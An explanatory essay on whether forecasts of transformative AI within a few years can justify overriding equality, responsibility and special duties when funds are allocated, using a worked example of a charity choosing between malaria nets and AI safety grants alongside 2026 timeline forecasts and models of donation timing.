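# Can short AI timelines justify setting aside equality, responsibility and duty when resources are allocated?

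## The question, its terms and the forecasts behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did. People with "short timelines" think it will probably arrive within a few years, roughly by 2030, and many of them conclude that money, talent and attention should go to preparing for it while there is time. That conclusion depends on ethics as much as on forecasts. A donor who gives money to AI research cannot use the same money to help a family in poverty, repair a harm they caused or keep a promise they made, and philosophers disagree about when the prospect of a much larger good permits someone to leave such things undone.

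The board of an imaginary charitable fund is choosing between two proposals. It can buy bed nets for families in places where malaria kills young children, or it can pay researchers who study how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. An adviser tells the board that such systems are only a few years away. Neither the price of a net nor the number of children who need one has changed since last week. Should the forecast change the board's choice?

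The reasoning that leads from the adviser's forecast to the AI proposal has five steps:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. What people do before then strongly affects how its arrival goes.
3. So resources do the most good now if they go to preparing for it.
4. When enough good is at stake, other moral principles yield.
5. So resources should go to preparing for transformative AI even where equality, responsibility or duty points elsewhere.

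Step 1 is a forecast and step 2 is a claim about cause and effect. Step 4 is a moral claim, and no forecast could establish it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat forecasts as one input to a decision, alongside values, available options and tolerance for risk. They point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may reasonably do different things. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers checked it.

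Step 3 also does not follow from step 2, because preparation as a whole could matter enormously even if one more grant changes nothing. In an online discussion of whether to move money from global health to AI, a reader named Simon said he did not believe his next dollar or hour would have any expected effect on AI, whereas he could see useful things to do with it in global health.

### The three commitments

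Egalitarians think it matters morally how people fare relative to one another, or whether institutions treat them as equals. A health ministry acts on this view when it builds a clinic in a remote district even though the same money would treat more patients in the capital. Prioritarians would often build the same clinic because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others fare.

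Responsibility means being answerable for a harm or risk because one caused it, allowed it or undertook to prevent it. A chemical company that has poisoned a town's wells has a reason to pay for clean water there, even if the same money would save more lives abroad.

In step 5, "duty" covers special obligations and constraints. A special obligation is a duty to particular people that arises from a promise, a role, a relationship or a past wrong. If a foundation has pledged three years of salaries to a network of rural clinics, it owes the third year's salaries even if it finds a better use for the money during the second year. A constraint is a moral limit on what anyone may do to people, even to bring about a better result. For example, the foundation may not defraud its donors to fund an excellent project.

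Each of these commitments can favour spending on AI. A company that builds dangerous systems plausibly has a responsibility to pay for making them safe, whether timelines are short or long. The five-step argument matters when the commitments and the AI work compete for the same money, as in the example of the board and the nets.

### Four things "justify" could mean

Suppose the board picks the AI proposal and says that short timelines justify the choice. It may mean that the families had a real claim, but a weaker one than the claims of everyone whom a badly handled AI transition would harm. The reason for funding nets still counts, but the reason for funding AI work *outweighs* it. To override a principle is to act against it because other reasons outweigh it. The board may then still owe something to the people who went without, such as making up for their loss later or at least giving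 them an honest explanation. In step 4, principles "yield" in the sense that they are overridden.

A forecast might instead *undercut* a reason, which happens when the facts behind the reason no longer hold. If a vaccine had already ended malaria in the region, the families would have no claim to nets from the board. Albert (2025) argued partly along these lines in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their time and money.) Albert wrote that a superintelligence aligned with human values would probably solve global health, pandemics and animal welfare, and asked why anyone who expects one would still spend money on them. A reader posting as tobycrisford replied that even if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were certain to arrive in five years and wipe out every disease, many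 children would die of malaria before then, and donations could reduce the number.

That reply seems right for nets. A net protects a child this season, and nothing that happens in 2031 changes that benefit. Albert's reasoning applies more strongly to a programme that trains doctors for the 2050s.

Albert also held that AI might bring extinction or a global totalitarian regime, and that these dangers are more pressing than the other causes. This claim about outweighing is in tension with the claim about undercutting. Future AI removes the need for today's health spending only if it turns out well, as Albert explicitly assumed, whereas the danger from AI outweighs health spending only to the extent that AI may turn out badly. A board can use both considerations if it gives each its own probability, but it cannot be confident of both outcomes.

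The board could also mean to *postpone*. It would then accept the families' claim in full but meet it only after the AI work. People often postpone money debts, and a creditor who gets interest may have no complaint. It is harder to see how this works with malaria, because some of the children with a claim this year will not be alive to receive anything later.

People sometimes say "justify" when they mean *excuse*. Suppose a board broke a promise because of a forecast that it had decent grounds to believe but that turned out to be badly wrong. A critic might think the board should have kept the promise but deserves little blame for breaking it. That excuse affects how we judge the board afterwards, but it doesn't give the next board a reason to break a promise.

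### Who allocates

Whether the argument works may depend on who is allocating the resources. A private donor spends her own money and has wide freedom over it. A foundation has grantees who have hired staff on the strength of its commitments. A government spends taxes on behalf of citizens, all of whom can demand equal treatment from it. An AI company helps to create the danger and also influences when it arrives. A student choosing a career allocates her own working life, to which hardly anyone else has a claim, and if the forecast is wrong, much of the loss is hers. So a defence of the donor's choice could fail completely as a defence of the government's. Practical limits differ too, and Sarma and colleagues note that the head of a leading AI laboratory and a funder of research may not be able to act equally fast.

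### What forecasters said in 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It published forecasts in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and more dramatic ones on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has kept the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) open for six years. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and reported its spring results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his estimate in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Sarma and colleagues summarise a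 much larger survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023.

| Forecast | The event | Central estimate | Condition or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Range across the authors |
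| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (one median per author) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | A single system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with sceptical judges | October 2032 | Wide spread among forecasters |
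| Ord in Forethought, 2026 | AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Given that AGI arrives before 2100 |
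| Grace and colleagues in Sarma and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years |
| Grace and colleagues in Sarma and colleagues, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | As above |

Only Ord's threshold is close to the transformative AI that step 1 requires. The Metaculus test mostly measures capability. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, describes a conversation in which the system must pass for human while exchanging text, images and audio. A system could do that without changing the economy much. The researchers in Grace's survey gave forecasts 69 years apart for two events that sound almost alike.

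The early milestones still matter to the board. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company will build an automated researcher before it knows how to make the system pursue the goals the company intends, and will then let the system build its own successors. If they are right, preventive work stops being useful at that milestone, perhaps well before civilisation visibly changes.

An adviser who passes on a date can easily leave out the conditions in the last column. The institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If a panelist holds that view and her median date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall chance reaches 50% only at a later date, when her conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The AI Futures dates also depend on a condition, that nobody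 deliberately slows down, so a forecaster who thinks a slowdown has a fair chance should expect later dates.

The November forecast is the newest, and it moved a long way. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had spent eleven weeks investigating research inside the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took the report to imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

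They then tried several ways of projecting the trend, and most gave dates for the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They rely on METR's estimate for one company, that company's record of how much of its research AI performs, and its employees' reports of their own productivity. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. Lifland and colleagues said that their own modelling, which they published in a hurry, might contain errors, but they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed.

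The group's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier within a year. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"), a January 2026 article by the Japanese technology editor 一色, reported that the group's new model had pushed the milestones back by about four years, with largely automatic coding in May 2031. By spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's personal median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. Metaculus's median for general AI hardly moved over a similar period. It was July 2032 in August 2025, September 2032 in a March 2026 copy of the page at Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026. All the Metaculus and panel figures predate METR's report, and some of those forecasters would presumably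 give earlier dates now.

Forecasters revise their estimates often, as people who follow evidence should. A board that commits ten years of money based on the latest median will therefore probably regret relying on so precise a date. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no set of past AGI forecasts whose target dates have passed, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are.

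Forecasters disagree about step 1 if it means that transformative AI will *probably* arrive by about 2030. The AI Futures Project and several heads of AI companies support that claim, but Ord, the institute's panel and the surveyed researchers do not, and the Metaculus median falls a little later. Step 1 is much safer if it means only that there is a serious chance of arrival by then. Ord gives about one in five for the next five years, and in August 2025 the Metaculus forecast put a quarter of the probability before the end of November 2027. This weaker claim may be all the board needs if money achieves far more in the early scenarios than in the late ones. Ord recommends hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its raw probability, but he warns against going further and betting that it will come early.

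### Resources that have already moved

Some people and organisations have acted on forecasts of this kind. In a May 2025 comment on Albert's essay, a reader named Yarrow reported that 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit, was making AGI its main focus, and that William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, had said he would work only on AGI from then on. The report is second-hand, but it fits Ord's impression that people already working on the AI transition hedge strongly towards early arrival and may have gone beyond hedging. Ord says he cannot be sure, because it is hard to know all the work being done.

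Shifting one's focus to AGI is not by itself evidence of deadline-driven reasoning, which means choosing what to do mainly by what one can finish before an expected date. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 might also rank it above every other problem. The date's influence is clearer in some personal decisions. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, which carries a Sky News report, quotes an expert named Becker who had stopped paying into a pension since coming to understand the trend in AI progress. That decision involved his own money and put most of the risk on him.

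Ord's example concerns working time. He hesitated to start *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close for a book to matter. After the book was published, he believed for a while that there was no time to write another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, from the first plan to the year or more after publication in which readers take it up. He has since decided that he gave the deadline too much weight, because on his own forecast there is about a four in five chance that transformative AI will not arrive within those five years.

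## How a deadline changes what money and effort can achieve

A problem is important if a lot depends on it, and urgent if waiting makes it harder to do anything about it. A ten-dollar tax refund that expires on Friday is urgent but unimportant. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2200 would be very important but not yet urgent, since a government that spent nothing on it this month would probably lose nothing by waiting. The adviser's claim to the board that transformative AI is a few years away mainly affects how urgent AI is. It makes AI more important only if an early arrival would go worse than a late one.

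To get from step 2 to step 3, the board must also compare what its money would achieve before the deadline with what nets would achieve. The usual way to do so is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For a grant aimed at AI, the board can divide the future into scenarios according to when transformative AI arrives:

Expected value = the sum, over all arrival scenarios, of probability × leverage × what is at stake

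Leverage is how much a given amount of money or work changes the outcome in a particular scenario. A forecast of when AI will arrive provides only the probability of each scenario. If a grant did the same amount of good whenever AI arrived, the forecast would not affect its value. Short timelines matter to the board only because some grants achieve more if AI arrives early and others achieve more if it arrives late.

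### The fund in numbers

Suppose the board has $100 million and nets save one life for every $5,000, so the whole fund would save 20,000 lives. These numbers and all the fund's numbers below are invented, but the price per life saved is realistic. *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a $276 million grant, made with a partner, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

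Now suppose that a badly handled AI transition could kill all 8 billion people alive. A grant that cut the chance of this by 2.5 in a million would save 8 billion × 0.0000025 = 20,000 lives in expectation, the same as the nets. (This counts nobody who has yet to be born.)

The board has two AI proposals, and either would use up the fund. The slow grant would train new researchers and build institutions, with few results for several years. The fast grant would pay experienced researchers to test existing safety methods on systems that companies are about to release.

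| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grant: cut in the chance of catastrophe | 2 in a million | 6 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Slow grant: expected lives saved in that scenario | 16,000 | 48,000 | 32,000 |
| Fast grant: cut in the chance of catastrophe | 8 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Fast grant: expected lives saved in that scenario | 64,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

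The slow grant does best on medium timelines, because on short ones its trainees are still students when AI arrives, and on long ones other funders would eventually have trained them anyway.

At first the board gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With these probabilities, the slow grant saves an expected (0.3 × 16,000) + (0.4 × 48,000) + (0.3 × 32,000) = 33,600 lives. After hearing the adviser, the board changes them to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

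| Probabilities (short, medium, long) | Slow grant | Fast grant | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 33,600 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 26,400 | 43,600 | 20,000 |

The new forecast puts the fast grant ahead of the slow one. The board's moral views haven't changed, since it counts every life equally in both rows. (A board that gave extra weight to the worst off would raise the figure for nets in both.) The fast grant moves ahead when the probability of short timelines passes roughly 37%, if the other two scenarios keep their original proportions. If the board became certain of short timelines, the slow grant would save only 16,000 lives, fewer than the nets. So a short timeline doesn't make every AI project better than every non-AI project.

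The example also shows that changing the forecast alone has a limited effect on the grant's value. Moving from a 30% chance of short timelines to complete certainty raises the fast grant's value from 28,000 lives to 64,000, a factor of about 2.3. If the board has overestimated the grant's leverage tenfold, the grant's value under the new forecast falls from 43,600 lives to 4,360, well below the nets. Tenfold errors are easy to make when estimating leverage of a few millionths. Simon, the reader who doubted that his next dollar would affect AI at all, was disputing leverage, so no change in the arrival date would resolve his objection.

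Funders know far more about what malaria nets achieve than about what AI safety research achieves. GiveWell investigated how well nets prevent malaria, how many children catch it and die of it in particular areas, and how long the nets keep working. It also thinks that half of the 92 million nets would have reached people without its grant. An AI funder should likewise subtract the research that someone else would have paid for, but no trials show how often a research grant averts a catastrophe.

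Leverage can also be negative. Safety research may make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and people worried about AI have helped to found companies that build it. Suppose the fast grant has a two in three chance of doing the good the board hopes for and a one in three chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value under the new forecast is then a third of 43,600, or about 14,500 lives, which is again less than the expected value of the nets.

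### Whether a near deadline gives more leverage

Some people think a funder should give scenarios in which AI arrives soon more weight than their probability alone would justify. They argue that few others will have started work on the problem by then, so each contribution adds more. They also argue that a hurried transition carries a higher risk of AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people), so there is more risk to remove.

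*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, accepts both points but argues that they leave out much that matters. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI, the world looks much as it does now, and AI safety funders have more money than they can spend well in time. If it happens by the end of 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and China has a substantial chance of leading. If it happens by the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had about twenty extra years to work out what to do.

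Extra years allow money and effort to achieve more. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. New organisations also need time to find good staff, and new researchers need time to learn. If timelines are longer, AI progress would probably also be slower once research is automated, and funders might then have a long time to hire AI workers under human control. They could spend far more money on such workers than they can on hiring people.

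If timelines are longer, governments and other philanthropists would have more time to notice the danger and fund work to reduce it, so an early donor's money would add less. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would lose much of the influence this gives them if a government project or Chinese companies took the lead.

Forethought's main addition concerns the last term of the formula. (It uses "leverage" for the last two terms together, the effect of the work and what is at stake.) Preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls under a dictatorship. Two of the researchers therefore estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, as a fraction of a nearly ideal future. Each multiplied four probabilities:

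1. fewer than twenty people do not end up controlling almost everything;
2. no other global catastrophe does lasting damage;
3. people with good enough values hold power;
4. those people avoid serious mistakes when they reflect on their values and bargain over them.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

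By the first researcher's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario, and by the second's it is worth 54% more. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027, before accounting for how likely each scenario is.

These numbers deserve little trust, as the researchers themselves say. They think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 highest. Their estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of nearly five, largely because one puts the chance that people with good enough values hold power at 57% and the other at 16%. The low figures for 2045 depend heavily on the assumption that more Chinese influence would make the future worse, and anyone who rejects that assumption will rate late arrival more highly. Even if the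 estimates are wrong, a larger cut in risk does not automatically mean a larger gain.

Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work on takeover risk today probably do the most good by focusing on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, because skilled labour would then be the scarcest resource. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For work on other dangers, such as a coup carried out with AI, it tentatively favours scenarios more than ten years away, because that work is useful only if people also avoid a takeover, and they are more likely to do so on long timelines.

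The board has money and no researchers, so this advice favours something like the slow grant. But even if the board weights the lives at stake in its three scenarios by the first researcher's figures, the slow grant still does better under the old forecast and the fast grant under the new one.

### Spending before the deadline or saving

A board that has chosen to fund AI safety must still decide how quickly to spend. Money spent early can pay for research that is finished in time, while invested money grows and can buy more later.

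Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, built a simple mathematical model of this choice. It treats all AI safety donors as one body with a fixed sum of money. If the donors have funded enough safety research by the time an AGI arrives, it is friendly. Otherwise, it kills everyone. The arrival date and the amount of research needed are both unknown, and each follows a log-normal distribution, whose long tail allows for very late dates and very large amounts. Once a decade, the donors choose what share of their money to spend on research, and they invest the rest. If the AGI is friendly, they gain value equal to the logarithm of their remaining money, so each doubling of that money adds the same amount of value.

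Dickens then searched for the spending schedule with the highest expected value. With a median AGI arrival date of 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. With a median a century away, the donors should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. With a median ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. Shorter timelines justify faster spending in this model, although 5% a year is still a modest rate.

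That low rate depends on how Dickens valued the leftover money. A commenter, William Kiely, objected that if a friendly AGI secures an astronomically good future, the donors' remaining funds are trivial, and they should just maximise the chance that the AGI is friendly. Dickens replied that his first version had worked that way. In it, donors spent much faster and, in some conditions, spent everything at once. He changed it because he thought the answer was too easy if money could buy only safety research. Two donors with identical timelines could therefore spend at very different rates if they disagree about what money will be worth after AGI.

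Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly. Cook and Corlouer (2022) use a more realistic model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Donors buy research and influence over AI developers, each extra dollar in a year buys less than the one before, and influence can become more expensive as other people compete for it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, in which early preparation achieves little, a middle stretch brings steep gains, and further work adds little again. The best spending rates range from about 5% to 35% a year. The highest rate applies when the median arrival date is 2030 and making AI safe is hard. If safety is just as hard but the median is 2050, the best rate falls to roughly 5 or 6%.

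Because the curve is S-shaped, someone who expects AI soon should sometimes still save for a late arrival. If donors are so low on the curve that nothing they do by 2030 would help much, but they could reach the steep part by 2045, it may be better to save the money for the later scenarios even though they are less likely. Cook and Corlouer found that this happens only occasionally, but it means that the belief that AI will probably arrive soon is not enough by itself to justify spending the money now.

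Donors can lose a lot by planning around the wrong date. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates the value of correcting a forecast, using his best guesses for the model's inputs. A funder that goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changes its plans to match, gains 40%. One that makes the opposite correction, from short to medium, gains 20%. On these guesses, being surprised by an early arrival is worse than being surprised by a late one, which gives some support to Ord's advice to hedge towards early dates.

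In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) returns to the question with his own savings in mind. He assumes that his money will no longer matter after "the singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world, and he wants to give an equal amount every year until then. If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if it were ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thought the two dates equally likely, he would put half his money on each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. For a full range of possible dates with a median of seven years away, he should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

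This is four times the highest rate in his 2021 results. The median is a little shorter, but much of the difference probably comes from the new assumption that leftover money is worthless. The newer model also ignores investment returns. When a commenter suggested that funds specialising in AI shares might return 50 to 100% a year, Dickens replied that a few years of spectacular returns are no reason to expect more of them.

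William MacAskill and Tom Davidson give more weight to the prospect of very high returns. In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss why a donor who takes transformative AI seriously might expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. They argue that donors should not treat AGI as a hard deadline for spending, and should spend most of their money during the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than before it.

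In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argues that a large donor should give away 30 to 50% of its present philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas a draft by MacAskill had suggested it might give 5%. The best argument for the higher figure is that other donors who expect rapid AI progress already own AI shares, so their wealth would grow too. A billion dollars might be half of all the relevant giving this year. If every AI investment then grows tenfold, the donor has ten billion, but that might be only 1% of relevant giving that has reached a trillion dollars a year. Carol N adds that organisations need years to learn their work and earn trust, however much money they later receive, and that people who wait until AI can run a foundation may by then have lost much of their control over events.

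This reply is strong if donors care about their share of total giving, but weaker if the AI transition produces new opportunities large enough to absorb a trillion dollars. The dispute also shows that "arrival" is too vague to serve as a deadline. Someone who thinks preventive work ends when AI automates AI research has to spend before then, while MacAskill expects the most valuable spending to begin around then.

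### Whether AI makes other work pointless

So far the forecast has changed only the value of AI grants. It could also lower the value of grants to other causes by weakening the reasons for them. Albert's claim that superintelligence would solve global health and animal welfare was an argument of this kind. The argument has three versions.

The first argument is that AI with human values will solve the other problems, so people needn't work on them now. But people can do good in the meantime, and many obstacles have nothing to do with a shortage of intelligence. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but patients still go without them when governments cut funding. AI may invent cheap cultured meat, but someone has to build the factories, regulators have to permit it and people have to want to eat it. An AI with ordinary human values also might not oppose factory farming, which most people support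 with their shopping, and might instead make the farms more efficient and much larger.

An optimist can answer that AI could design better factories, that investors made rich by AI could build many of them at once, and that people would change their habits if cultured meat became far cheaper. That might well happen, but it depends on particular facts about the meat industry and gives no general reason to expect the same for tuberculosis or domestic violence. The same reasoning also implies that people could postpone work on many AI safety problems, which the argument's defenders don't intend, because future AI that is so good at solving problems might solve those too.

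The second version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, after which nothing else will have mattered. But a 10% chance of catastrophe reduces the expected value of other work by at most about 10%, and by less if the work does good before the catastrophe. People do not usually stop treating the sick because of the risk of nuclear war. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand from nuclear weapons and one in ten from AI. The higher risk from AI justifies spending more to reduce it than to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons, but his estimate still leaves a 90% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely can use this argument, but only against projects that take a long time to do good.

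The third version of the argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will become obsolete, so everyone else should save their money and wait. Waiting is sometimes right, and a thirty-year plan for truck drivers' pensions may be a poor use of effort now. But if the board has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, it has no reason to rate the project lower. Waiting also has drawbacks, since experienced staff leave and nobody may be around to adapt the work when the change comes. A plan for governing AI systems that nobody has built yet is also at least as likely to become obsolete as a plan for vaccinating children.

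Forecasts of total transformation have failed before. Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nuclear weapons changed warfare enormously, but older weapons and forms of statecraft still mattered. This suggests that a board should assign some probability to slower and more uneven change from AI, although the analogy proves little, and AI may be more disruptive than the bomb.

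In all three versions, AI is a bottleneck through which everything valuable about the future must pass. Even if that is right, work in other fields can affect what comes through. Disease surveillance, for example, would help if someone used AI to start a pandemic. AI can also raise the value of other work. Controlling the ingredients for biological weapons does only modest good while most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to use them. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and controlling them becomes much more valuable.

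A more moderate critic might say that AI removes only part of the value of other work, perhaps half or more. That is plausible for some projects, but the board would have to estimate the loss for each one.

Defenders of the five-step argument can accept all these replies and still reach step 3. Their main claim is that AI is so important that the best work on it does more good, and showing that other causes keep their value doesn't answer that. Under the adviser's forecast, the fund's nets still save 20,000 lives and the fast grant still saves 43,600 in expectation, though this comparison depends on the leverage estimates. Whether a larger expected value settles what the board ought to do is a further, moral question.

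### Quick help for people alive now

Short timelines can also be a reason to help people sooner. A charity might be able to afford only one of two programmes. A pain-relief programme would help 100 patients this year and nobody afterwards. A school programme would give an equally large benefit to 20 people every year for twenty years. If nothing interrupts it, the school programme does four times as much good, providing 400 benefits rather than 100.

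Suppose transformative AI would end the school programme's benefits by making its lessons useless or unnecessary. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the school programme provides about 257 benefits in expectation, still far more than pain relief. If the chance is 20% a year, it provides about 99, slightly fewer than pain relief. The forecast reduces the expected value of distant benefits, as an interest rate would, but leaves immediate ones unchanged. This result assumes that AI ends the benefits. If educated people cope better with the transition, the school programme could become more valuable instead.

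Nets belong with the quick programmes. A net lasts about three years, so a board that buys nets today needs to worry about AI only if it expects a transformation within that time. A good transition might make nets more valuable than they look, because a child whom a net keeps alive until AI helps to cure malaria could live a much longer and healthier life. The board also has to weigh the possibility of a bad transition, which would cut that life short.

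Donors and charities that have good reason not to fund work on AI still have to choose between quick and slow projects, and a forecast of short timelines should affect that choice. To some people, a donor who expects AI to change the world beyond recognition and responds by buying painkillers seems to have missed the point. That objection is reasonable when the donor could do a lot about AI, but much weaker when the donor's money would have almost no effect there, or when a health charity's supporters gave for health.

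Coefficient Giving, which supplied most of the money for the Congo nets, is already giving faster to present needs, although not because it expects a deadline. It raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, calling the increase a "one-off surge". Its main reason was that it expects its principal backer and other funders to give more in future. Carol N similarly argues for spending early on AI because, if much more money is coming, a dollar probably does more good before it arrives.

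Funders outside AI can adjust in other ways too. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternatives to meat, puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. He thinks that funders of animal welfare and global health have barely changed their plans in response, and advises them to ask which obstacle would remain if science suddenly sped up. In his own field, AI might solve the technical problems of growing meat, but governments could still ban its sale. Short timelines therefore make work on regulation look more worthwhile, and laboratory research relatively less so.

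A reader posting as Dicentra found it strange that anyone would adopt such short timelines without asking whether to move into AI altogether. Conrad agreed that people in his position should consider it, and admitted that staying in their current field might be a form of denial. But he thought most of them knew that field much better, and that an AI funder would often do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI organisation.

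## The argument that very high stakes outweigh other moral reasons

If the leverage estimates are right, the fast grant is the best of the board's three options, but it doesn't follow that the board ought to choose it. A moral constraint forbids a surgeon from killing one patient to give his organs to five others, although five deaths are worse than one. A father has a prerogative to pay for his daughter's piano lessons with money that would relieve much worse hardship elsewhere. A prerogative is a permission to do less than the impartial best, usually because the best would require a large sacrifice from the person acting.

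According to step 4 of the argument, principles like these are outweighed when enough good is at stake. Philosophers have developed this idea most carefully in the debate about longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of today's main moral priorities.

### From the best option to what one ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first argue that in the most important decisions people now face, the best option overall is one that is nearly best for the far future, because so many people may live then. They count funding AI safety among the promising examples. They then argue that people ought to choose such options:

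1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. In the most important decisions today, the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the prerogatives are comparatively minor.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

The first premise is the stakes-sensitivity principle. A "near-best" option can fall somewhat short of the best, and in one of their illustrations it must provide at least 90% of the available benefit. Under the adviser's forecast, the nets provide 46% of the fast grant's expected benefit and the slow grant provides 61%, so neither would qualify as near-best by that threshold.

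Greaves and MacAskill support the principle with familiar judgements. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong, because a life is at stake. In wartime, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. The principle is also modest, since someone who believes that torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child first, can accept it without giving up that belief.

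An earlier draft by Greaves and MacAskill, from 2019, contained a broader principle, that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be outweighed, so one ought to do whatever is best. Step 4 of the five-step argument resembles this principle. The 2021 principle gives step 4 much less support, because it covers only cases that involve no serious constraint.

If the board has $100 million uncommitted in the bank, nobody has a special claim to the money and the board members give up nothing of their own by spending it. The principle therefore applies, and it favours the fast grant. But if the board has already pledged the money to rural clinics, or could raise it only by telling donors that their money will buy nets, a serious constraint or obligation may apply, and the principle doesn't settle what the board should do. The board might still have some justification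 for breaking its word, but it would need a different argument.

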